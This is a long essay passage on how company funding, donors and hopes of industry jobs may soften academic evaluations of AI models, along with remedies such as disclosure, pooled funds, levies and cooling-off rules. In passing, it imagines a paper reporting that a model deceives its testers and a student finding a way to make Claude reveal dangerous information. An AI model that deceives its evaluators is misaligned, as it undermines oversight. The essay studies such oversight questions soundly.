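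Credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, show a narrower kind of leniency. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) used other agencies' ratings as a benchmark and found that analysts inflated their ratings of companies they were about to join. It found no sign that they inflated their ratings of other companies. Tabakovic and Wollmann describe the effect as modest, roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) found that stock analysts made biased forecasts and recommendations in the year before they joined a company they covered.

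Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, look quite different. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. The study measured toughness by the damages the SEC won, whether the case also led to criminal proceedings, and whether the lawyers charged the company's chief executive.

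SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defended clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues, and the more a firm specialised in this work, the tougher its recruits had been. Compared with the cases of lawyers who joined a typical firm, the cases of those who joined a firm more specialised than three-quarters of the others had 28% higher damages and were 6.8% more likely to involve criminal proceedings and 7.4% more likely to include charges against the chief executive. There were also some signs of leniency, such as weaker results on some measures among Washington-based lawyers who later joined specialist firms.

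deHaan and colleagues couldn't see the cases that SEC lawyers chose not to bring. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at a watchdog group, made a similar point to The New York Times, saying that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached court. A lawyer could be fierce in court and still have quietly dropped an investigation a year earlier. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, judged the research on whether staff departures had weakened the SEC to be inconclusive.

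Both hypotheses can be true of the same people. *The Job Rating Game* (Kempf, 2019) studied 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of complex securities. Accurate analysts were more likely to be hired by the big investment banks that sold these securities, and analysts became more accurate when their prospects of such a job improved. But analysts who were optimistic about one particular bank's securities were more likely to get a job at that bank. According to ProMarket, Kempf also found that analysts' ratings of their future employers got worse in their last year at Moody's.

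### Which hypothesis fits AI evaluation

The law firms that hired SEC lawyers could profit from their past toughness, because clients wanted someone who knew how the SEC wins cases and the accused companies, rather than the law firms, had paid the damages. A patent examiner who rejects a firm's applications takes up that firm's time and may disappoint its clients, without demonstrating a skill the firm badly needs. Overseers therefore seem more likely to be tough when a future employer values the skill involved and the toughness hurts someone other than that employer.

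AI companies need people who can find faults in their models, and some pay outsiders who report them. A student who discovers a new way to make Claude reveal dangerous information has shown Anthropic the ability it looks for in a safety tester. But publishing the discovery would also embarrass Anthropic, whereas a law firm loses nothing when a future recruit wins a case against someone else.

The student can avoid this problem by telling Anthropic about the fault privately and publishing after the company has fixed it. This is often the responsible choice, since an unfixed fault may help criminals. It also helps the student's career, because it shows skill without causing the company much embarrassment. Career concerns may therefore have little effect on how many technical faults academics find, but more effect on how long the public waits to hear about them and how serious they sound in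 the paper.

A researcher who shows that a company broke a promise to test a model before release may need as much intelligence as one who finds a technical fault, but this criticism of the company's conduct doesn't show a skill that its safety team needs. The company might also wonder whether the researcher would criticise it publicly or share its secrets after joining. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, which partly concerned their contact with outside evaluators, gives applicants some reason to think that companies care about this risk.

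The leniency hypothesis is therefore more plausible for criticism of conduct, and the toughness hypothesis for criticism of technical faults. Many evaluations involve both. A paper might report that a model deceives its testers and add that the developer had told the public otherwise. An author who wants a job at that company could keep the impressive experiment and cut the sentence about the developer. The result would still be accurate, but readers would be less likely to learn that the company had misled them.

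Companies sometimes hire people who have criticised their conduct. Kevin Klyman helped to produce an index grading Google and other developers on how much they disclose, and then went to work for Google. This is evidence against the claim that companies blacklist everyone who criticises them. It is weaker evidence about harsher critics, because Google's score was in the middle of the range and the index was mostly a request for information, not an accusation of wrongdoing.

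Competition between companies also gives critics some protection. If a paper annoys OpenAI, its author can apply to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which may even welcome criticism of a rival. But competition doesn't help an academic who argues that all the companies are moving too fast, or that the law should let outsiders inspect every frontier model. Students who don't know which company might hire them have a reason to avoid offending any company, much as patent examiners were generous to firms that were only potential employers.

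Even this pressure has limits, because many company employees have similar worries. More than a thousand of them signed the July 2026 letter, which BetaKit describes as a call for American infrastructure that could pause or slow AI development. Tsimerman publicly welcomed it days after announcing that he was joining OpenAI. A student who wants a way to slow AI down would find many future colleagues who agree. Warning that AI in general is dangerous is probably less risky for a career than accusing one company of dishonesty.

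### Losing critics and discouraging them

Universities can also lose critics when researchers leave for industry, even if nobody ever softened a paper. Someone might criticise OpenAI freely for ten years, then join Google DeepMind for its computing power and stop publishing.

Akcigit and colleagues found that after researchers moved to industry, the number of papers they published each year fell by about 65% relative to researchers who moved between universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found a fall of about 57% after five years, relative to people who took tenure-track jobs. They estimate that the public misses out on roughly 1,000 AI papers a year as a result, but warn that this figure could be too high if researchers publish more than usual just before a move to attract offers. Neither study counted papers that criticised companies.

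Some of the missing papers exist inside the companies. Brad Carson, a former university president who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic and by staff of leading AI firms, told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. He didn't name the employers. Molly Kinder, who studies AI's effect on workers, expected economists who joined Google and Anthropic to push for the release of more data, but thought it would be a loss if they could no longer speak freely. She pointed out that few experts both understand the technology and have the public's trust.

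Departures can also make it harder for other academics to study AI. Before Koyejo joined Meta, one of his doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model that other academics can examine freely. When a professor leaves, the university may also lose a place where students could learn to do this work.

The hope of an industry job can affect many more researchers than the number who leave for one. Suppose 100 doctoral students evaluate AI models, 40 of them want to work for the companies, and the companies hire 10. Universities lose 10 possible critics. But if the hope of being hired makes people cautious about criticizing the companies, all 40 may have been cautious for years, including the 30 who never got an offer. Counting departures, as The Atlantic did, would miss those 30.

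The two effects also call for different remedies. Universities could reduce departures by offering researchers better pay and more computing power. Stopping people from joining the companies they oversee might reduce the temptation to please a future employer, but Kempf warns, as do Tabakovic and Wollmann, that such restrictions can also discourage effort or keep talented people from taking oversight jobs.

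### A study that could settle the question

Researchers could adapt the patent study to AI. They would collect several years of papers that test models from more than one company and find out where the authors later worked. Readers who didn't know the authors' names or later jobs would score each paper's treatment of each company, with separate scores for the faults reported, how seriously they were treated, and whether the company's conduct was criticised.

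Suppose some academics who tested AI models later joined Google. If they had been lenient in the hope of a job, their papers should be milder about Gemini than other papers testing the same version, but no milder about Claude or GPT. The difference should be larger when Google is hiring many researchers. If tough evaluations help researchers get hired, future Google employees should instead have found more faults than their peers, including in Gemini. Kempf's results suggest that future employees might be better evaluators in general but more lenient toward Google.

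This comparison would miss students who were equally gentle with every company. To detect that, researchers could compare students who hope for industry jobs with students who have little to gain from pleasing the industry, such as those whose scholarships commit them to government jobs after graduation. The two groups would differ in other ways, so it would help to compare how each group's papers change when the companies start hiring more people.

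Published papers also can't show what students decided not to write, a limitation that also weakened the SEC study. Researchers could ask a large group of new doctoral students to keep confidential lists of the projects they considered and why they dropped them. The students would have to start their lists before applying for jobs, because people who already work for a company may remember their earlier choices differently.

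An experiment with recruiters at AI companies could measure more directly how much criticism hurts an applicant's chances. The recruiters would rate invented candidates who were identical except for one paper. The paper would describe a new testing method, reveal a serious fault in the company's model, or show that the company had broken a safety promise. To encourage honest answers, the researchers could promise to use the ratings to introduce the recruiters to real candidates. If recruiters liked the candidate who found the fault but avoided the one who exposed the broken promise, students would be right to treat the two kinds of criticism differently. The companies would have to let their recruiters take part, and a company that holds criticism against applicants would have a reason to refuse.

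## Ways to protect independence and their limits

Universities and funders can guard against the effects of company money and career concerns before better evidence arrives. The easiest safeguard is disclosure, which doesn't remove researchers' ties to companies but lets readers take them into account. In July 2026 the philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and Craig Callender published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose their links with industry. O'Connor and Callender (2026), in *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, explained that technology companies now sponsor a lot of research on AI ethics, and that philosophy has almost no disclosure rules. About 170 people had signed the letter by then.

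### What authors would have to disclose

*An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (Leiter Reports, 2026) reproduces the proposed list, under which authors would declare jobs, consulting, grants, investments, free access to data or models, past affiliations and close personal relationships with a company's employees. The list would cover a professor who gets free use of Claude or one whose spouse works at OpenAI, but it would miss most career concerns because it leaves out jobs that authors hope to get.

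In *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Victor Kumar (2026) agreed that authors should disclose industry funding, but argued that the letter's rule on personal relationships was too broad. Kumar also objected to asking for disclosures on old papers and to retracting papers whose authors had failed to disclose. Patrick Lin, who signed the letter, wrote in the comments on O'Connor and Callender's post that it was probably impossible to work out who had sponsored 20 years of conference trips. Callender replied that drug companies used to win doctors over with trips to places like the Bahamas. Another commenter suggested that each author keep a single public register of interests and refer readers to it, which would save much of the work of disclosure.

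Kumar was more worried that people who think AI companies are as harmful as tobacco companies would have little reason to stop at transparency, and might use the disclosures to shun colleagues or reject their papers. When another commenter, Daniel Greco, asked what later steps the organisers had in mind, Callender said they were asking only for transparency. Callender also described a middle course used at the University of California, where academics can accept tobacco money but doing so triggers a special review. Kumar's fear is reasonable, since the letter invites journals to consider doing more, but it is a better argument against bans than against disclosure. Kumar also argued that a few industry-funded enthusiasts hardly skew a literature that is mostly critical of AI. Callender replied that even a small share of biased work can do great damage, and pointed to the handful of people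 who promoted climate change denial.

AI conferences differ on disclosure. NeurIPS, one of the largest, asks authors to declare their funding and competing interests, while the main organisation for language-processing research had no such requirement when Bosten and Kleinberg checked. A useful disclosure can be short. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report from a British defence research institute, has a two-sentence note about Google's support, so readers know that a company with a stake in the rules on access helped pay for advice about them.

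### The evaluators' own standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has a voluntary standard called AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for an evaluation, including enough access, time and computing power, control over the analysis, and openness about methods. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses the standard's rule that people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family own shares in it.

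SecureBio helped write the AEF-1 standard and has published how it applies it. It discloses whether a developer paid for the work and never accepts payment that depends on the results. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but not unfavourable findings. SecureBio tells readers whether any removals affect its conclusions and whether it had too little access. But the standard can't make a company provide more. When OpenAI cut short SecureBio's time with the Astra model, SecureBio could only warn readers.

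AEF-1 also judges one evaluation at a time. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, argue that this overlooks whether evaluators can keep working. An evaluator might meet the standard one month and lose its free computing the next. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and found that teams that designed their own tests, but didn't control the computing, data or models they needed, were at most partly independent. This finding follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes being able to run tests and continue them. Their concern is still reasonable, because a company can usually withdraw free credits more easily than a foundation can take back a grant.

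Some of these rules may become official. In June 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to help decide how much independence outside evaluators should have under the EU's code of practice.

### Experiments in which disclosure backfired

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. The best-known example is an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore reported in 2005 in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. People guessed the value of the coins in several jars. They saw each jar briefly from a distance and received advice from someone who had examined it more closely. Guessers were paid more for accurate guesses. Some advisers were also paid more when the guess was accurate, while others were paid more when it was high. The researchers disclosed this conflict of interest to some guessers but not to others.

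Advisers whose pay depended on accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with a hidden conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Guessers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice more, but not enough. Their average guess was about $18, compared with about $17 when the conflict was hidden. The advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the guessers to discount what they said, and they may also have felt that a warning gave them permission to mislead.

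Later experiments had mixed results. In 2013 Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters found that disclosing advisers' interests neither helped nor hurt. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could avoid a conflict of interest often did so if they would otherwise have to disclose it. Sah later found that disclosure could make advice less biased in settings such as medicine, where it reminded advisers of their duty to put the other person first.

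An AI evaluation differs from the coin experiment because other researchers can repeat it, and an evaluator who exaggerates may lose their reputation. The 2014 result is probably the most relevant to universities. A professor who knows that a company's name will appear on every paper may turn down the company's grant, but only if other money is available.

Disclosure also depends on readers using the information well. In a 2012 experiment led by Aaron Kesselheim, doctors read summaries of invented drug trials. They trusted company-funded trials less, but marked down rigorous trials about as much as weak ones. In a 2019 trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues gave some peer reviewers the authors' conflict-of-interest statements and withheld them from others. The statements made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. So disclosing a conflict of interest may do little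 to help readers correct for bias in an evaluation, and may lead them to distrust good evaluations unfairly.

### Pooled funds

A pooled fund collects money from several sources and lets someone else decide who receives it. Alignment research already has a large one, the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with about £15 million. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* put the total at £27 million by February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon also contribute, as do charities and public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia. AISI received more than 800 applications for the first round, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

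AISI staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, which expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says its money pays for more projects that have already passed review and doesn't influence the selection. But the written rules in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, issued before OpenAI joined, let each funder score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. There is no public record of whether any company did so.

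Two members of the advisory board also have company ties. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a release from Britain's science ministry, lists Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind and Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University. It doesn't mention that Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, though it could easily have done so. The release says that the advisory board leads the project, but not that it chooses the grants, so these ties may not matter much.

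The Alignment Project is also better suited to supporting research than oversight. Its criteria favour new ideas over incremental work and include whether the research fits industry or regulatory needs. A proposal to run the same safety test on every new version of ChatGPT would probably score poorly on originality.

### Why a company can still withdraw

A firewall between funders and grant decisions stops a company from choosing who receives grants. The pooled fund's 60 grants average £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution covers about 12 of them. If a panel alone chooses the recipients, OpenAI can't exclude its critics, though it can still refuse to contribute next time. Its departure would cut the fund by about a fifth, and the loss would be spread across all applicants. A professor with a direct grant from OpenAI could lose all of it after publishing a harsh paper.

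The people who run the fund would bear the whole loss, however, so they may start to avoid funding OpenAI's critics even if the professors aren't worried. A firewall can control how a company's past contributions are spent, but it can't make the company keep contributing.

Companies can reduce this problem by giving up control of a large sum in advance. Meta did so for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on its platforms. Kalkar and colleagues report that Meta put $130 million into a trust and can't take it back, but the board still relies on Meta to add more money.

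A pooled fund can also stop for other reasons. AISI had promised to open a second round in summer 2026, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely that year. AISI gave no reason, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund for testing AI companies. Each leading company would contribute about 0.05% of what it invests in general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that nobody worked with one company for too long. Assessors could then write an unfavourable report without risking their next contract. But contributions would be voluntary at first, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would start the fund.

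Only a legal duty to pay would remove the threat that companies withdraw their funding. American companies already have to finance the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises their auditors. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar levy on AI companies, run by an administrator that neither the companies nor the evaluators control. The levy would reserve money for repeating tests and for newcomers to the field, which could help universities. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations that might receive some of this money, but their example from banking is persuasive. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they didn't like a rating.

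Illinois has passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to commission independent audits every year from 2028. Because the developers commission the audits, each will presumably still choose its own auditor. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who now runs the auditing nonprofit AVERI, has suggested that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

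A compulsory fund would have drawbacks too. It would need staff, rules and appeals, and one administrator's opinion of what makes a good evaluator would affect the whole field. If it mainly rewarded researchers who had already published a lot, it could reinforce industrial selection, the process by which company money has already helped some methods spread.

### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Academics can avoid company money by taking funding from private donors, but some of the biggest donors have close ties to Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. He works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who provides most of Coefficient's money, invested in Anthropic in 2021.

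Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led that investment round. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned online article, reports that he is also the main funder of SaferAI, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety and ranks Anthropic first. An Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on its methods.

The funders disclose these relationships. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says many of its staff belong to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants, or have close personal ties with them. It argues that these ties create conflicts but also give staff useful knowledge. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife. He has argued that the policies he supports would mostly reduce the value of those shares, but accepts that this won't reassure everyone. Coefficient's chief executive said in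 September 2026 that "you don't necessarily want" AI companies regulating themselves, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

Tallinn has expressed ambivalence about his investment in Anthropic. He told a Semafor reporter in 2023 that it was good to have a company focused on safety, but that founding another AI company also spread the technology. That year he also signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a six-month pause, which would have applied to Anthropic. SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score from 2.2 to about 1.7 out of 5, which is some evidence against favouritism.

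*Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no sign that Karnofsky's job had influenced Coefficient's grants. Its claim that nothing existed to prevent such influence is overstated, since Coefficient has a conflict-of-interest policy for all its staff. The public can read only a summary of the policy, so outsiders can't judge how well it works.

These ties may soon involve much more money. Semafor quotes an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new charitable assets, and expects Coefficient, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, to handle a good deal of it. If a donor's wealth is mostly Anthropic shares, its budget falls when Anthropic does badly. A professor funded by that donor could lose funding because of a damaging report about Claude, even if nobody at Anthropic or the foundation intended to punish anyone. Donors could prevent this by selling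 the shares before making grants and paying several years of a grant in advance.

Dependence on a few donors is risky even if none of them has a conflict of interest. Redwood Research's annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. Redwood had savings and kept working, and the fall may only reflect the timing of large grants. A university group without savings would have had to lay off staff. METR has tried to reduce this risk by finding donors outside the usual AI safety foundations.

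### Public money and computing

Government grants free researchers from the need to please a company or a wealthy donor. In the United States, the National Science Foundation has funded some university research on AI safety through a $10.9 million programme, but it ran the programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

Public computing can replace some of the computing credits that companies give researchers. The NSF has led a pilot of a National AI Research Resource since 2024, and Britain opened Isambard-AI, a large public supercomputer in Bristol, in 2025. These machines let academics study open-weight models, but not closed models such as Claude and GPT. The American pilot also relies partly on donations from technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The Alignment Project relies partly on company contributions too. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that channels public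 money into the project, reports that Amazon was to supply up to £5 million in computing credits.

Government support can be less dependable than company support. Britain's Labour government cancelled a planned supercomputer in Edinburgh soon after it took office in 2024, then revived it the following year. In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NSF's budget by more than half. Congress rejected most of the cut, but by then the agency had cancelled more than a thousand grants.

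Political pressure can also affect which subjects researchers study. In April 2025 the NSF announced that it would no longer support research aimed at combating misinformation if the results could be used to restrict protected speech. Companies publish little about misinformation, so this removed public money from a subject where academics were especially useful. A researcher who wants to criticise both AI companies and how the government handles them may be safest with several small grants from different sources, though applying for them takes time away from research.

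### Rules for individuals

Researchers can refuse company money. MINT Research reports that AVERI accepts no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives, but accepts credits for using models from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also takes donations from ordinary employees. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AI company employees contributed to the $7.5 million AVERI had raised by its launch. Brundage said that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That may well be true, but many probably also own shares in their employers.

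The research nonprofit FAR.AI charges frontier companies for its services. FAR.AI's *We are committed to transparency* says that the nonprofit has strict safeguards for its independence, and that working for free would subsidise private companies. Universities could make the same argument for charging to test a company's model, since students or taxpayers would otherwise cover the cost. But evaluators who charge may worry about losing a client, which is why AEF-1 and similar rules focus on payments that depend on results.

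People who own shares in an AI company can sell them or recuse themselves from work on that company. Selling removes the financial interest, but former employees sometimes can't sell until the company allows it. Recusal is quicker and is what AEF-1 asks for. It works well in a large organisation with other qualified staff, but in a university group with one expert on AI agents, it may mean that nobody does the evaluation. It also doesn't address conflicts that concern the whole industry. Jacob Coxon could avoid judging OpenAI, in which he owns shares, but his views on a law that applies to every AI company would still affect what those shares are worth.

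Rotating evaluators limits the familiarity that grows when the same evaluators and company staff work together for years. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotation for evaluators who work inside companies. But each new team has to learn the company's systems, and there are few teams to choose from.

Cooling-off periods address career concerns by making people wait before they join a company they have overseen. Under an American law for accountants, a firm can't audit a company for a year if the company's chief executive or chief financial officer worked on its audit while at that firm. The law restricts the firm, and the accountant remains free to take the job.

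No comparable rule covers academics who test AI models, and a strict one could do more harm than good. A one-year ban would cost the doctoral student in the earlier example $250,000 in extra pay, and many students would choose a different subject to avoid it. Credit rating agencies in the United States have a milder rule. When an analyst leaves to join a company whose debt they helped to rate in the previous year, the agency has to check whether the conflict of interest affected the rating. Universities could similarly ask another group to repeat a student's evaluation of Gemini if the student joined Google within a year. The student would lose no pay, and the prospect of a repeat might discourage leniency, but it wouldn't help with projects that students decide not to start.

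A fellowship could pay researchers to stay out of industry for a time. The American government's CyberCorps programme does something similar in cybersecurity. It pays for students' education, and they agree to work in government for about as long as they received the scholarship. Those who don't complete the service must repay the money. An AI version could require fellows to avoid internships and jobs at AI companies for two years after an evaluation. But students with the best offers would be least likely to apply, and their career concerns may matter most. CyberCorps also depends on government hiring, and after the federal hiring freeze of 2025 some graduates struggled to find jobs that met its conditions.

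Stephen Casper has pledged never to work for a Big Tech company. A personal pledge like this costs a university nothing and is easy to understand, but it doesn't affect his students' plans, and he could change his mind.

### A company grant or a smaller public one

Suppose a university group must choose between two three-year funding offers. OpenAI offers £900,000 and promises not to veto or edit anything the group publishes. A public funder offers £540,000. Each project costs £60,000, so OpenAI's offer would fund 15 projects and the public funder's would fund 9. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.

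OpenAI's money does less harm to new methods, which others can test, than to judgements about safety, which people have to trust. Suppose it reduces the value of a project that develops a method by 5%, and the value of one that judges whether models are safe enough to release by 60%. Let *m* be the share of the group's projects that develop methods. The company grant is then worth

15 × (0.95*m* + 0.4(1 − *m*))

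publicly funded projects, compared with 9 for the public grant. The two are equal when *m* is about 36%. If the group spends more of its effort than that on methods, it should take OpenAI's money.

This assumes that both funders keep paying. Suppose instead that they pay once a year, and that there is a 30% chance that OpenAI stops after the first year because the group has published something embarrassing. The group would then lose two-thirds of the projects OpenAI's grant was meant to fund, so that grant would pay for 12 projects on average. If there is also a 15% chance that a new government cancels the public grant after a year, the public grant would pay for 8.1 projects on average.

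| | Projects with the company grant | Projects with the public grant | Share of method work above which the company grant is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both funders keep paying | 15 | 9 | 36% |
| OpenAI might stop | 12 | 9 | 64% |
| Either might stop | 12 | 8.1 | 50% |
| OpenAI pays everything in advance, the public funder might stop | 15 | 8.1 | 25% |

The timing of the payments matters a great deal, even though OpenAI has no veto in any row. A group negotiating with a company should therefore ask for payment in advance as well as the freedom to publish. Payment in advance does not remove the group's hope of a second grant or its students' hopes of jobs at OpenAI.

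The calculation is hardest to apply to evaluations of OpenAI's models, because their value depends on the result, which the group can't know in advance. If the group shows that GPT gives dangerous answers, anyone can check, and readers may trust the finding more because it goes against the group's funder. They will be less likely to trust a finding that nothing is wrong. A group that mainly wants to hold companies to account should probably take the public grant and do fewer projects, while one that mainly develops methods can take the company's money and let someone else evaluate OpenAI's models.
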